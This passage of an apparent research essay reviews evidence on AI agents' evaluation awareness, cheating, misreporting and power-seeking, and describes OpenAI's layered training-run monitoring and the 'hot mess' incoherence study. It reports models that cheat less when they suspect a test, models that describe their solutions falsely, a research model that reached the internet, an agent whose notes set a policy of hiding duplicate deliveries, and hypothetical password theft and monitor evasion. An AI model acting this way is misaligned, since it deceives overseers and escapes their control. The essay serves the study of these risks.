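The problem had become more obvious by November 2026. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' results, says Claude Fable 5.2 questioned what was real throughout the simulated year. It recalled details from the research paper about the test, and treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and customer complaints as possible test questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished in twelfth place. Its low score may therefore reflect caution about the test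 as much as a lack of business skill.

Models can also misbehave less when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task with an obvious chance to cheat, then added one sentence saying the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
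| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less even without the sentence. This fits the main finding of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026), that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. On a wider set of environments, peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and the next most honest model, Opus 5.5, about 30%. But in some of the runs that at first looked honest, the model described its own solutions falsely. The work took a couple of days and covered few environments, so peralice calls it very tentative.

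If these rates held generally, a developer who tested Fable 5.2 in an environment it recognised would see cheating in 7% of attempts, and could expect about five times as much in environments it didn't recognise. The gap for power-seeking might be larger or smaller, but nobody has measured it in the same way.

Anthropic measures how often its models treat a situation as a test. Its reviewers use tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about in which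 direction or by how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

These figures come from the model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. A more useful figure would be how often a model acquires money or access without being asked to. A search of 2026 publications by and about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google turned up no such rate, though the search may have missed one in a long system card. Without it, readers can't tell whether these incidents happen in one task in a hundred or one in a million.

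Andon Labs has started to avoid the simulation problem by using real businesses. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents think up their own companies and compete to make the most profit from real customers. Eight of the businesses shown on its website had made a total of 11 sales and lost $1,142. Agents that earn so little have few opportunities to gain much influence, but the test could become informative about power-seeking if the agents improve.

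### How closely OpenAI watches its training runs

Whether intermediate steps go unchecked depends on the developer's arrangements, and OpenAI described its own in several publications in the autumn of 2026. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

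OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that, after a series of incidents, OpenAI would end internet access during such training. Without that access, an agent has fewer opportunities to acquire power.

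As of late October, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers:

1. Probes read the model's internal activity for signs of trouble.
2. Another model reviews what the agent is doing.
3. An investigative agent looks into suspicious cases.
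4. A further automated investigation follows, and people respond to what it finds.

The November page adds that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the page, says a job also stops automatically if the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

This is intermediate oversight, because it can end an episode early. Its effect on what the agent learns depends on how the developer treats flagged attempts. Suppose an agent takes a password in 10% of its attempts and the monitor catches half of them. If the developer discards the flagged attempts, the undetected half still earn whatever extra reward the password brings, and training still favours taking it. A large enough penalty for flagged attempts would discourage taking passwords, but it could also teach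 the agent to evade the monitor. On its October page, OpenAI treats evasion as a separate problem and discusses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide.

This kind of monitoring also does not change the optimisation horizon, so ordinary training can still reinforce the first step of a long fraud if the monitor misses it.

In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) set out the company's three main approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It also discusses where each falls short. For outcome-based training, monitoring during the run has an advantage over the other two because it observes the agent in the same situations that produce its reward, so it could expose an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

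### Failures without a goal

An agent needs some consistency to gain power and keep it for later use. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that failures in long tasks are often inconsistent, which would make a steady pursuit of power less likely. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a coauthor, had proposed in 2023 that more intelligent beings tend to behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory.

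They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance measures how much its behaviour changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by error, so it runs from 0, when a model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its average behaviour is right and all its error comes from variance.

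Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge, software repairs scored by unit tests, and questions such as whether an AI would accept being disconnected. In nearly every setting, incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time it was asked about disconnection.

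Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were more coherent on easy questions but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these networks larger reduced bias much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right objective before they learned to pursue it consistently.

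Difficulty is an alternative explanation, because models reason for longer on harder questions. A model may get a few easy questions wrong in the same way every time because of a fixed misconception, but guess on hard ones. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much less consistent, though about equally accurate.

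That comparison rules out differences between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that length causes incoherence. A model may ramble because it is already confused. The study also found that a larger reasoning budget made most models slightly more coherent, which supports this reading. If length itself caused incoherence, a larger budget should have made them less coherent.

The definition causes a bigger problem for anyone interested in power-seeking. Hägele and colleagues tried three versions of their measure, including one based on squared error. In that version, suppose a model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. Then

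bias² = 2(1 − p)² and variance = 2p(1 − p)

so the error is 2(1 − p), and incoherence is simply p.

| Behaviour on a question with four options | Incoherence |
|---|---|
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 0% |
| Is right half the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer | 50% |
| Is right 95% of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer | 95% |
| Is never right and picks evenly among the three wrong answers | 33% |

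The third model makes only one kind of mistake, yet it counts as far more incoherent than the fourth, which picks its wrong answers at random. Likewise, an agent that runs the shop honestly in 95% of attempts and steals the same wholesaler's password in the other 5% would have an incoherence score of 95%. A high score therefore means that the model often does something other than fail in this way, and the failures may still serve a goal.

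This matters most for rare, serious misconduct. Tarsney's results suggest that an agent might seek power only when it has a good chance of success. Such an agent would behave well most of the time and look incoherent on this measure.

Extrapolating from the study is also risky because its models date from 2025, and much stronger ones now run a simulated business for a year. *Vending-Bench 2* reports that the best of these use their tools at a steady rate throughout, with no sign of getting worse. Their misconduct can also persist. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate deliveries, and a written policy can keep an agent behaving the same way long after it would otherwise have drifted.

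Hägele and colleagues expect variance to build up over a long task unless something corrects it. They tested one correction, averaging the answers from several attempts, and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts while bias stayed the same. If half of a model's error comes from variance, averaging 32 attempts cuts that share to about 3%. They point out that an agent acting in the world usually can't average attempts, because it can't unsend an email and try again. But it can reread its notes, check its work or ask a second model to review a plan, and any of these might make its conduct more consistent, whether good or bad.

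The researchers also distinguish between bias that arises because a model fails to learn what its training rewards and bias that arises because the training rewards the wrong thing. They believe their own tasks had little of the second kind. Where the reward is badly specified, they worry that this second kind will make up most of the remaining error as models improve, because capable models will make few other errors. A reward based on a shop's year-end balance, with no check on how the agent earned it, is badly specified. As the agent improved, it would more reliably delay paying suppliers until 1 January to raise that balance.
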